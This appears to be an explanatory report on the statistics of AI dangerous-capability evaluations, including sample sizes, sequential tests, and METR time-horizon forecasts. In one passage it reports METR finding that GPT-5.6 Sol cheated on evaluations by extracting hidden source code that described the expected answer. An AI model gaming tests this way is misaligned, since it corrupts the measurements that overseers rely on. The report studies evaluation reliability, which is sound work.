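At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts exclude only success rates above 26%. Excluding rates above 5% takes 59 attempts if none succeeds, 93 if one does, and 124 if two do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 attempts without a success for a 1% limit.

A safe model can also fail such a test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% limit, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. If it does, the tester can't certify it without more attempts.

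*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats absence as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. It gives exact tests for small samples, along with curves showing how likely a test of a given size is to certify a safe model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

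The sequential probability ratio test usually needs fewer attempts than a test of fixed length, because the tester checks the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a harmless success rate of 1% from a dangerous one of 5%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless rate by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides them by 5. The tester declares the capability absent when the odds have grown by a factor of 19, and present when they have fallen by the same factor.

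Declaring the capability absent takes 72 attempts if none succeed, and a single success adds 39 more. Two successes in the first eight attempts are enough to declare it present. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the test takes about 107 attempts on average, by the standard approximation, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes 181. This is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The frequent checks don't inflate the error because the stopping limits already account for them.

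The chance of wrongly clearing at least one dangerous capability grows as a developer tests for more of them. If it tests ten capabilities and each is exactly at its limit, a 5% error rate on each test gives a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include the Bonferroni correction for this situation, along with a less strict alternative by Simes. With Bonferroni and ten capabilities, the number of failures needed to clear each one rises from 59 to 104. This makes the developer more cautious because the correction guards against false reassurance, but applying it to claims that a capability is present makes missed dangers more likely.

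All these numbers apply only to independent attempts on varied targets, so items from the same family and repeated attacks on one network provide less evidence. Even with independent attempts, testing for very rare events soon becomes impractical. Kaur asks when a series of failures at least halves the odds that the harm rate is r rather than r/2. Even 100,000 failures can't do this if r is below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000.

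Making attempts more skilful helps more than adding attempts. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time if a model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were acceptably safe. One failure by that team divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 failures with a standard set of prompts to reduce the odds as much, if the prompts provoked harm 0.1% of the time from the dangerous model and 0.05% from the safe one. If a team succeeded equally often against both models, its failures would provide no evidence, however high its success rate. These rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones.

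Researchers who compare people with and without access to a model often mistakenly report "no significant difference" as if it meant no effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test instead. Before the study, the researchers set the largest effect they would consider harmless, and they claim safety only if the data show that the effect lies within that limit.

### A rule that returned "undecided"

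*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) provides a rare published example of a decision rule written before the first test. Its 142 questions cover the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises, and its threshold marks an acceptable level of knowledge rather than a hazard. Under the decision rule, models fail if the leading model's whole interval lies below the threshold and pass if it lies wholly above. If the interval contains the threshold, the verdict is undecided and the rule requires more questions.

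The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of the 137 scored questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes the 95% threshold, so the test couldn't establish whether the model had crossed it. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would be needed to show that it falls short.

To pass, a model would have to get at least 136 of the 137 questions right. Even a model with a true score of 97% would pass only about 8% of the time. A test this size is therefore close to useless for confirming that a good model is above a 95% threshold, though it can easily show that a poor one is below it.

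The verdict also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. If two of the questions marked correct had wrong keys, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the verdict would become "fail". This is plausible, since Epstein had already corrected one key, which raised the number of questions needed for a verdict from about 205 to 350.

Epstein names other weaknesses. The leading model has the highest of 28 noisy scores, so luck probably raised its score a little. The rule sets no maximum number of questions, so a tester who keeps adding questions and rechecking will eventually get a false verdict more than 5% of the time. Epstein also raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing results, reasoning that one error in ten is too many for a clinical rule. The latest verdict is undecided at either threshold, but such a change generally lets a tester influence the outcome.

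With a hazard test, someone would still have to decide what to do while the result was unclear. AusClinBench's rule is to add more questions, which is reasonable when waiting does little harm. For a model near a dangerous threshold, the calculation above favours putting safeguards in place while the tester writes the questions.

### Tests that miss the danger

The delays so far come from noise in the score. A tester can also be late because the tests don't detect the capability even when the model has it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, and the tester's estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected. If the tests detect dangers at a constant rate k along the scale, and the AI system has gone a distance d past the threshold,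 the chance that the tester has noticed is:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−k·d)

Poor tests cause two problems. Bias is the gap between the estimated danger and the real one, and it settles at about 1/k. Lag is the time between the crossing and its detection.

In the first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems become more dangerous by 1 unit per time step. With sensitive tests, the expected lag is 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it is 1.5 steps, and the tester has just under a 10% chance of never noticing the crossing. If one step were seven weeks, the time between leading models, the lags would be about 3.5 and 10.5 weeks.

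The results get much worse when the tests cover mainly the milder dangers. Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity drop sharply above 6, as might happen if nobody had yet written harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing then rises to 40% with the weaker tests, but is only about 10% with the better ones, because they usually catch the crossing between 5 and 6. When nearly all the tests lie above 6, the tester badly underestimates the danger until AI systems reach that level. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spreading effort between tests near the current level of ability and tests well beyond it.

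The numbers are illustrative. The model leaves out false positives, so its estimates of danger can only be too low, and it can't show how often a noisy score leads a tester to declare a crossing too soon. Bova and colleagues do note that a developer working to a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and commission further tests to justify the dismissal. This is a weakness of the precautionary rule, which by design produces many warnings about models that have not crossed.

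### Rulings on mixed evidence

Developers don't always apply a numerical rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, describes the Critical level of cyber capability in words, and no single test score corresponds to that description. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.

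OpenAI ruled on GPT-6 Astra in two stages, in August and September 2026. In the first, it applied the precautionary rule without giving a number. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

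On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. The inconclusive period had lasted 25 days, compared with 6.6 months in the example above. OpenAI shortened it by gathering more evidence about the same model, whereas a tester who runs one fixed test on each new release has to wait for the models to improve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but used a different one that it remembered.

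OpenAI therefore built a second, confirmatory version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate on 20 items can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the score alone is weak evidence of Astra's exact ability. But Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it could not have recalled from public reports. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

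Mixed evidence of this kind has an advantage over a single score because the separate tests are unlikely to share the same faults. It also suits a threshold that refers to real systems instead of test items. But nobody can calculate how often such a judgement would be wrong, and another company with the same evidence might have made it a month earlier or later.

Numerical thresholds require judgement too. For biology, OpenAI compares Astra's scores with what it calls indicative thresholds. One test has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that went wrong, three for each of 52 procedures, and its threshold is 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. If answers to questions on the same procedure have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 5.7 points, so Astra crosses even under the proof rule. But the threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, and a different 12 experts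 could easily have set it several points higher or lower.

OpenAI set the thresholds for some newer tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below all of these thresholds. On one test, in which models predict how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. An interval around the 0.40 would cover the noise in Astra's result, but not the experts' uncertainty about where the danger begins.

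## Forecasting a later crossing from noisy scores

When no model has reached the threshold yet, a forecaster can fit a line to the scores of past models and extend it. If the line is y = a + b·t, where t is the release date, a the line's height at the starting date and b its slope, it reaches the threshold T at:

t* = (T − a) / b

For a test score, y is in percentage points. For a time horizon, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so b is in doublings per year.

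The precision of t* depends on how much of the error in the scores is shared by all the models and how much is independent, such as one model's lucky runs. For m models with an average release date t̄, the variance of the crossing date is approximately:

Var(t*) ≈ [ σ²(shared) + σ²(ind) × ( 1/m + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ) ] / b²

The 1/m term comes from the uncertainty in the line's height at the middle of the data. The fraction after it comes from the uncertainty in the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance between the middle of the data and the crossing. Adding models shrinks both terms but doesn't change the shared error.

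Suppose the models came out at even intervals over the past year, the line has reached 35%, and scores rise 30 points a year. The forecast date for crossing 50% is then six months from now. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and half of that variance is shared. The table gives the standard error of the crossing date in months.

| Models in the fit | From independent errors | From shared error | Total |
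|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Using eight times as many models reduces the total by only a third. A forecaster has few models to add, because a new leader appears only every seven weeks, or seven or eight times a year.

The same applies to time horizons. If a suite's tasks are unusually easy for AI models and lengthen every horizon by a factor of 1.5, the estimated crossing date is log₂(1.5) × 131 = 77 days too early at a doubling time of 131 days. Fitting the line to fifty models instead of five doesn't reduce this error. It also can't be detected from the fit, because a shared error moves all the points together and doesn't scatter them around the line.

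### METR's forecast of a one-month horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and used it to forecast when AI models would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to become useful. They fitted a trend line to the horizons of 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days.

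To get an interval for the doubling time, they used a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the horizons and fit the line again.

After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. Drawing whole families first serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered standard error.

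Kwa and colleagues also perturbed one ingredient at a time to see how much it moved the one-month date. They resampled the tasks, then the runs, then the models. They varied the weighting of task families and the strength of a penalty in the curve fit, and they multiplied each task's human time by a random factor as large as the differences they had seen between people. They plotted the spread from each source and put the overall 80% interval at about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later limit, which doesn't fit the two-year width.)

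This interval assumes that the trend since 2019 continues. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued instead, the researchers expected a one-month horizon around 2027. They had little confidence in that forecast because it was based on only seven models.

### Why the slope is surer than the level

The error bars on single models are wide, but Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI models. If a suite happens to contain the easier ones, every model's horizon lengthens by a similar factor, which raises the trend line but hardly changes its slope.

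Their data support this. Between pairs of models, success rates across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.7, much of it because all models do better on short tasks. After they allowed for each task's length and each model's ability, a correlation of 0.38 remained, so some tasks were harder or easier for many models than their length suggested. If the errors in the horizons had the same correlation, averaging over any number of models would still leave at least √0.38, or about 62%, of a single model's error.

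Overlapping error bars are a poor guide to whether a trend is real. METR calculates each model's interval by resampling the tasks separately for that model, so the published bars include all of the error that models share, even though most of it cancels in a fitted slope.

The argument is strongest for models of similar ability. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds depends on one-step tasks that take people a few seconds, while o3's horizon of 110 minutes depends on much longer ones. If the long tasks are easy for AI, o3's horizon rises and GPT-2's does not change, which makes the slope too steep. The models in the long trend therefore share only part of the error.

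### Slope errors grow with distance

For a distant threshold, an error in the slope matters much more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The crossing would come 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

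The next table applies the 95% interval for the doubling time to thresholds at different distances from o3's 110 minutes.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Days at 166 per doubling | Days at 240 per doubling | Spread, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.1 | 353 | 510 | 157 |
| 40 hours | 4.4 | 738 | 1,067 | 329 |
| 167 hours (one month) | 6.5 | 1,080 | 1,562 | 482 |
| 2,000 hours (about a year) | 10.1 | 1,675 | 2,422 | 747 |

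At 207 days per doubling, a shared error of a factor of 1.5 moves each of these dates by 121 days. That is more than the slope error moves the 8-hour date in either direction, but about half as much as it moves the one-month date.

The forecast date also depends on the starting point. Counting 6.5 doublings of 207 days from o3's release gives December 2028, about half a year before METR's central estimate. METR's date is later because its forecast starts from the trend line, and o3 scored above that line (p = 0.006). A forecaster has to decide whether such a model is an outlier or an early sign of faster progress, and no number of extra runs on o3 would have settled that.

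### New tasks and new corrections change the slope

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over 6.5 doublings, that brings the crossing forward by 221 days. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon, which brings the crossing forward by only 83 days.

The old estimate lies just outside the new 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. A bootstrap only resamples the tasks already in a suite, so it can't show how models would do on other kinds of tasks. Its interval may therefore be too narrow for a forecast that should still hold after the suite is next revised.

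There is a similar problem with the error sources METR listed in March 2026. Using another curve shape or correcting for noise in human task times would shorten mainly the newest models' horizons. That noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

A simplified example with two models shows what that does to a forecast. Suppose one model has a horizon of 3.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, has one of 12 hours. The doubling time is then 102 days, and a one-month horizon is 389 days away. One of METR's corrections for noisy task times cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. If the older model's horizon stays the same, the doubling time rises to 162 days and the one-month horizon is 720 days away. The correction delays the forecast by eleven months, but lowering Opus 4.6's horizon without changing the doubling time would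 delay it by only 67 days. A line fitted to many models would change less, but the newest models always strongly affect its slope because they are at the end of the line.

Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. METR thinks the successes are genuine, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks.

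Even failures on easy tasks can distort the long end of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, much as the penalty METR removed had.

Correcting for noise in task times reduces the disagreement between curve shapes. With that correction, four versions of the success curve put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement is encouraging, but all four versions used the same uncertain estimate of the noise.

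Cheating adds an error that varies by model. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, counting these attempts as successes makes the trend too steep, and counting them as failures may make it too shallow.

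### Whether each doubling is equally hard

A straight line on METR's chart treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this fixed relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others.

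They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and about 30 minutes, and elsewhere stays close to METR's straight line. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard approach on all 12 measures they tried.

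The new estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore has little effect on the latest model's estimated horizon, but it does affect a slope that starts with the models of 2023. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

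Their result is more worrying for thresholds beyond the longest tasks. The suite they analysed stops at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily from there to 167 hours. That stretch is 2.5 doublings, or 324 days at 131 days per doubling. If it contains another flat region, models could cross it in a few weeks. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the crossing could take much longer than 324 days, and more precise scores on shorter tasks would not reveal this.

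### Test noise compared with other uncertainty

Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, but their two-year interval accounts for neither. The table compares some of these effects for the one-month forecast, starting from o3 and a doubling time of 207 days.

| Change | Shift in the one-month date |
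|---|---|
| Shared error of a factor of 1.5 in the horizon | 121 days either way |
| Doubling time at either end of its 95% interval | 267 days earlier to 215 days later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last | 320 days earlier or 432 days later |
| Threshold of 80% success instead of 50% | 414 to 535 days later |
| A month's work for an insider instead of an outside contractor | 481 to 863 days later |

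The first two rows describe measurement errors. The third describes a slight bend in the trend, in either direction, which would make the first two doublings take a total of 393 or 435 days instead of 414. Noise in the scores could easily hide that three-week difference, but the two bent trends reach the one-month threshold more than two years apart.

Past data can't rule out such bends. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's newer results compared four shapes for the growth of ability: a steady trend, two that speed up and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, even after models going back to 2019 were added. But their forecasts differed widely, and the one that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

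Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and AI systems that help with AI research to speed it up. There is now some evidence of acceleration. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold that was a year away at the old rate would be 6 months away at twice that rate, and between 4 and 9 months away across the interval. On the example test at the start of this section, score errors would shift the date that much only if every model's score were wrong by several points.

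The last row of the table concerns the meaning of "a month's work". METR timed outside contractors and its own maintainers on a few real problems from its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI performance matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. A model that can do a contractor's month of work may therefore be two to four doublings short of doing a maintainer's. The sample was tiny, but the effect would matter even if the true ratio were only 3.

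Real work also tends to be messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear goals or irreversible mistakes. After controlling for task length, each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates still rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which suggests that messiness delays a crossing without changing the slope of the trend.

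Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmark horizons and that the gap is widening. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies, although this record covers only four months at one company. The two findings may be compatible, because none of METR's tasks showed more than 8 of the 16 signs, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would show between 9 and 15. Naam's data are more relevant to a threshold defined by real research.

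### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

METR's forecast now looks too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks than the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

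The 2025 trend implied a much shorter horizon. If the best horizon had doubled every 207 days starting from o3, it would have been about 10 hours when Astra came out in September 2026. Doubling every 166 days, the fast end of the interval, would have brought it to about 15 hours, still well short of a working week of about 40 hours.

A one-month horizon is two doublings beyond Astra's, so the crossing would come in April 2027 if the new rate holds. An error of a factor of 1.5 in Astra's horizon would move that date by 64 days, still well before mid-2028, the start of METR's 80% interval. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, in which METR had little confidence, has been more accurate so far. The change of tasks may explain some of the gap, but an error shared equally by all the horizons would have to make them about four times too long to explain it.

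This concerns tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on judgement tasks in the same update. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A threshold that depends on such judgement could be crossed much later.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead forecast scores on three tests of AI agents. They first fitted a line that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating reflects how often users of a public website prefer the model's answers to those of other models. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict the test score from the rating. One advantage is that the ratings cover many more models than any single agent test does.

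The method was checked on 38 models and six older tests by fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 points when scores were predicted directly from the release date. The total error from items and runs on a 500-item test is at most 2.2 points, so most of the error probably came from the trend and the differences between models.

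| Test and threshold | Best guess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software), 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research), expert level | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

All three intervals extend much further towards later dates than earlier ones, as expected when the slope is uncertain. The first two forecasts assume the best published scaffolds. With a simple scaffold, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified moved 22 months later, from March 2026 to January 2028, which is far more than noise on a 500-item test could plausibly move it.

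Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models with the best scaffolds would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points lower. On their curve, that gap corresponds to a delay of roughly three months, a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues' prediction of 54% for leading models with a simple scaffold was too low. The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that Devstral 2, an open-weight model, averaged between 54% and 71%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new practice of training models to reason at length before they answer.

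Progress on RE-Bench was also faster than Pimpale and colleagues' best guess. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) matched or beat the average expert's eight-hour result in 86% to 100% of attempts on the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered. The comparison is loose, because METR counts successes while the forecast used average scores, and METR's suite has only five of the original seven tasks. It suggests that models reached expert level about ten months before the predicted date. That is inside the forecast's 95% interval, but the interval is almost eight years wide, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

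## How much more runs and more items can remove

A tester who wants a more precise crossing date can pay for more runs, more items or both. The tester can estimate in advance how much each would help:

1. Run a pilot, in which a model near the threshold attempts a sample of the items several times.
2. Estimate the variance between items, the run-to-run variance and the correlation within families.
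3. List the combinations of items and runs that the budget allows.
4. For each combination, calculate the standard error of the score and divide it by the slope to get the standard error of the date.
5. Stop adding runs and items once another source of error is at least twice as large as the error they reduce.

The fifth step follows because the squares of independent errors add. If the prompt causes an error of two months and the test an error of one month, the total error is 2.2 months. Removing the test's error would reduce the total by only about a week.

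### The pilot

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot in which a model attempts 100 randomly chosen items ten times each. The tester uses the results to estimate the run-to-run variance and the variance between items. The tester then picks the number of runs, K, using Miller's rule that more runs stop helping once the run-to-run variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance between items.

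A tester who wants the standard error to be within 10% of what unlimited runs would give needs ten runs per item if the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Three runs per item are enough if the model always solves a third of the items, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest.

The rule shows when more runs stop helping, but not whether the date is precise enough. A test with 40 items and ten runs per item satisfies the rule, yet the date still has an error of about two months if scores rise 30 points a year.

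A pilot of this size takes 1,000 runs, about as many as a full METR evaluation, so a tester whose runs last for hours has to use a smaller one. The sample should contain whole families, as Miller recommends, because a few items from each would give a poor estimate of the correlation within families. The model also has to score near the threshold. If it fails nearly every item, its results are a poor guide to the variances at 50%. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and the sample sizes needed to detect a given difference.

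### The error in the date for different designs

The next table gives the standard error of the crossing date in months. It assumes a threshold of 50%, scores that rise 30 points a year, and independent pass/fail items with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It also assumes that the tester knows the slope exactly and that the setup and grading add no error.

| Items | 1 run per item | 4 runs per item | Unlimited runs |
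|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 228 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the noise floor, which is the item-sampling error for n items, √(1/(12n)), divided by the slope. Halving the floor requires four times as many items.

For a fixed number of runs, new items reduce the error more than repeats do. With 400 runs, the error in the date would be 2.0 months for 40 items run ten times each, 1.4 months for 100 items run four times each, and 1.0 month for 400 items run once each. The run-to-run part of the error depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading them over more items reduces only the part due to the choice of items. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding repeat runs only after using every available item. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026)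 reaches the same conclusion for altered versions of software problems, and its agents run once on each of 20 variants.

That advice ignores the cost of writing items. If each item costs c and each run costs r, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is:

K = √( (E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (c / r) )

Suppose an item costs $2,000 to write and check, a run costs $20, and the tester will use the test on ten models. Each model's share of an item's cost is then $200, so c/r is 10. If chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, E[σ²] is twice Var(x), and the best number of runs per item is √20, or between four and five. These prices are invented, but expensive items are worth running more than once.

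To work out how soon a test of a given size could confirm a crossing, the tester can adapt Miller's sample-size formula to a fixed threshold:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / δ²

Here δ is the distance above the threshold, and each z is 1.64 for a 5% chance of the corresponding mistake. Three months after the crossing, the best models are 7.5 points above the threshold. To have a 95% chance of confirming the crossing by then, a test needs about 480 items with one run each, 240 with four runs each, or 160 with unlimited runs.

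Miller recommends at least 1,000 items for comparing two models, because detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 items in his example. The example repeats his mistake about how much pairing reduces the variance, and correcting it lowers 969 to about 730.

### When runs hardly help

If the model always solves half the items and never solves the other half, the other two columns of the table have the same figures as the first. The noise floor for 100 items is then 2.0 months instead of 1.2.

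Real tests lie between the two extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks repeatedly, it either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If runs of the same task were independent, METR's fitted curves would predict about 60%. The share is high partly because some tasks were far too easy or too hard for the model.

Tasks near a model's own horizon give a fairer comparison. If chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only 29% of tasks would give the same result in all six runs. For GPT-5, about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon did. If the model has a 50% chance on the remaining third, the floor is 1.6 months for 100 items and 1.1 months for 228. Repeated runs are still worthwhile in that case, but they remove less than a fifth of the error of a single run.

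If the threshold is read as a score on this exact test, only these items count, and the last column would be zero. Run-to-run noise would remain, and it shrinks slowly as runs are added. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) had a model attempt 54 variants of robot tasks 50 times each, for an overall score of 34.6. It then repeatedly drew six attempts per variant at random and recalculated the score, which fell between 30.7 and 38.5 in 95% of the draws. The standard error with six attempts is therefore about 2 points, or 24 days if scores rise 30 points a year. Halving it would take 24 attempts per variant.

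Detecting small differences between software agents takes even more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of the full test per agent, four times as many as a two-point improvement. On their 500 problems, each agent would need 18,000 attempts to detect that one point, which is 12 days of progress at 30 points a year.

### How many independent items a test is worth

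To allow for families, a tester can calculate how many independent items the test is worth. For families of equal size m and a correlation ρ between items in a family, the effective number is:

n(effective) = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, or 2.9 per family. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same family, the suite gives about as much information as 117 independent tasks, and the noise floor under the table's other assumptions rises from 0.8 to 1.1 months. It rises to 1.5 months if a third of the tasks are always solved, a third never, and a third half the time.

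The suite is probably equivalent to fewer than 117 independent tasks because its families differ in size. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each family contains between 1 and 20 tasks, so the average task belongs to a family that is larger than average. If that family had five tasks, the suite would be equivalent to only 76 independent tasks. METR limits the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size.

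Writing more tasks of the same kinds adds little precision. If the correlation between tasks in the same family is 0.5, the current suite is equivalent to 117 independent tasks, and doubling it to 456 tasks within the same 79 families would raise that to 135. Adding still more tasks to those families could never raise it above 158 (79/0.5). Doubling both the tasks and the families would raise it to 235.

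This limits how much automatically generated variants can help. A program can turn 28 software problems into 560 by renaming variables or rearranging code without changing what it does. If scores on variants of the same problem have a correlation of 0.9, the 560 items give only as much precision as 31 independent ones. Such variants can show whether a model depends on superficial details, but they add little precision to a crossing date.

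### What a larger suite achieved

METR's move to its current suite shows how much adding tasks can reduce test noise. METR reported that the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the number that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. The table compares the 95% intervals for five models' time horizons before and after the change. The last two columns give the width of each interval in doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit.

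| Model | Old interval, minutes | New interval, minutes | Old width | New width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–94 | 32–106 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 48–165 | 74–201 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68–281 | 117–480 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110–1,268 | 170–729 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40%. At 131 days per doubling, its standard error fell from about 118 days to 70. The interval would have narrowed by 14% if only the increase in total tasks from 170 to 228 mattered, and by 33% if only the increase in long tasks from 14 to 31 mattered. The second figure is much closer to 40%, so most of the improvement probably came from the long tasks, although METR also removed 15 tasks and corrected others.

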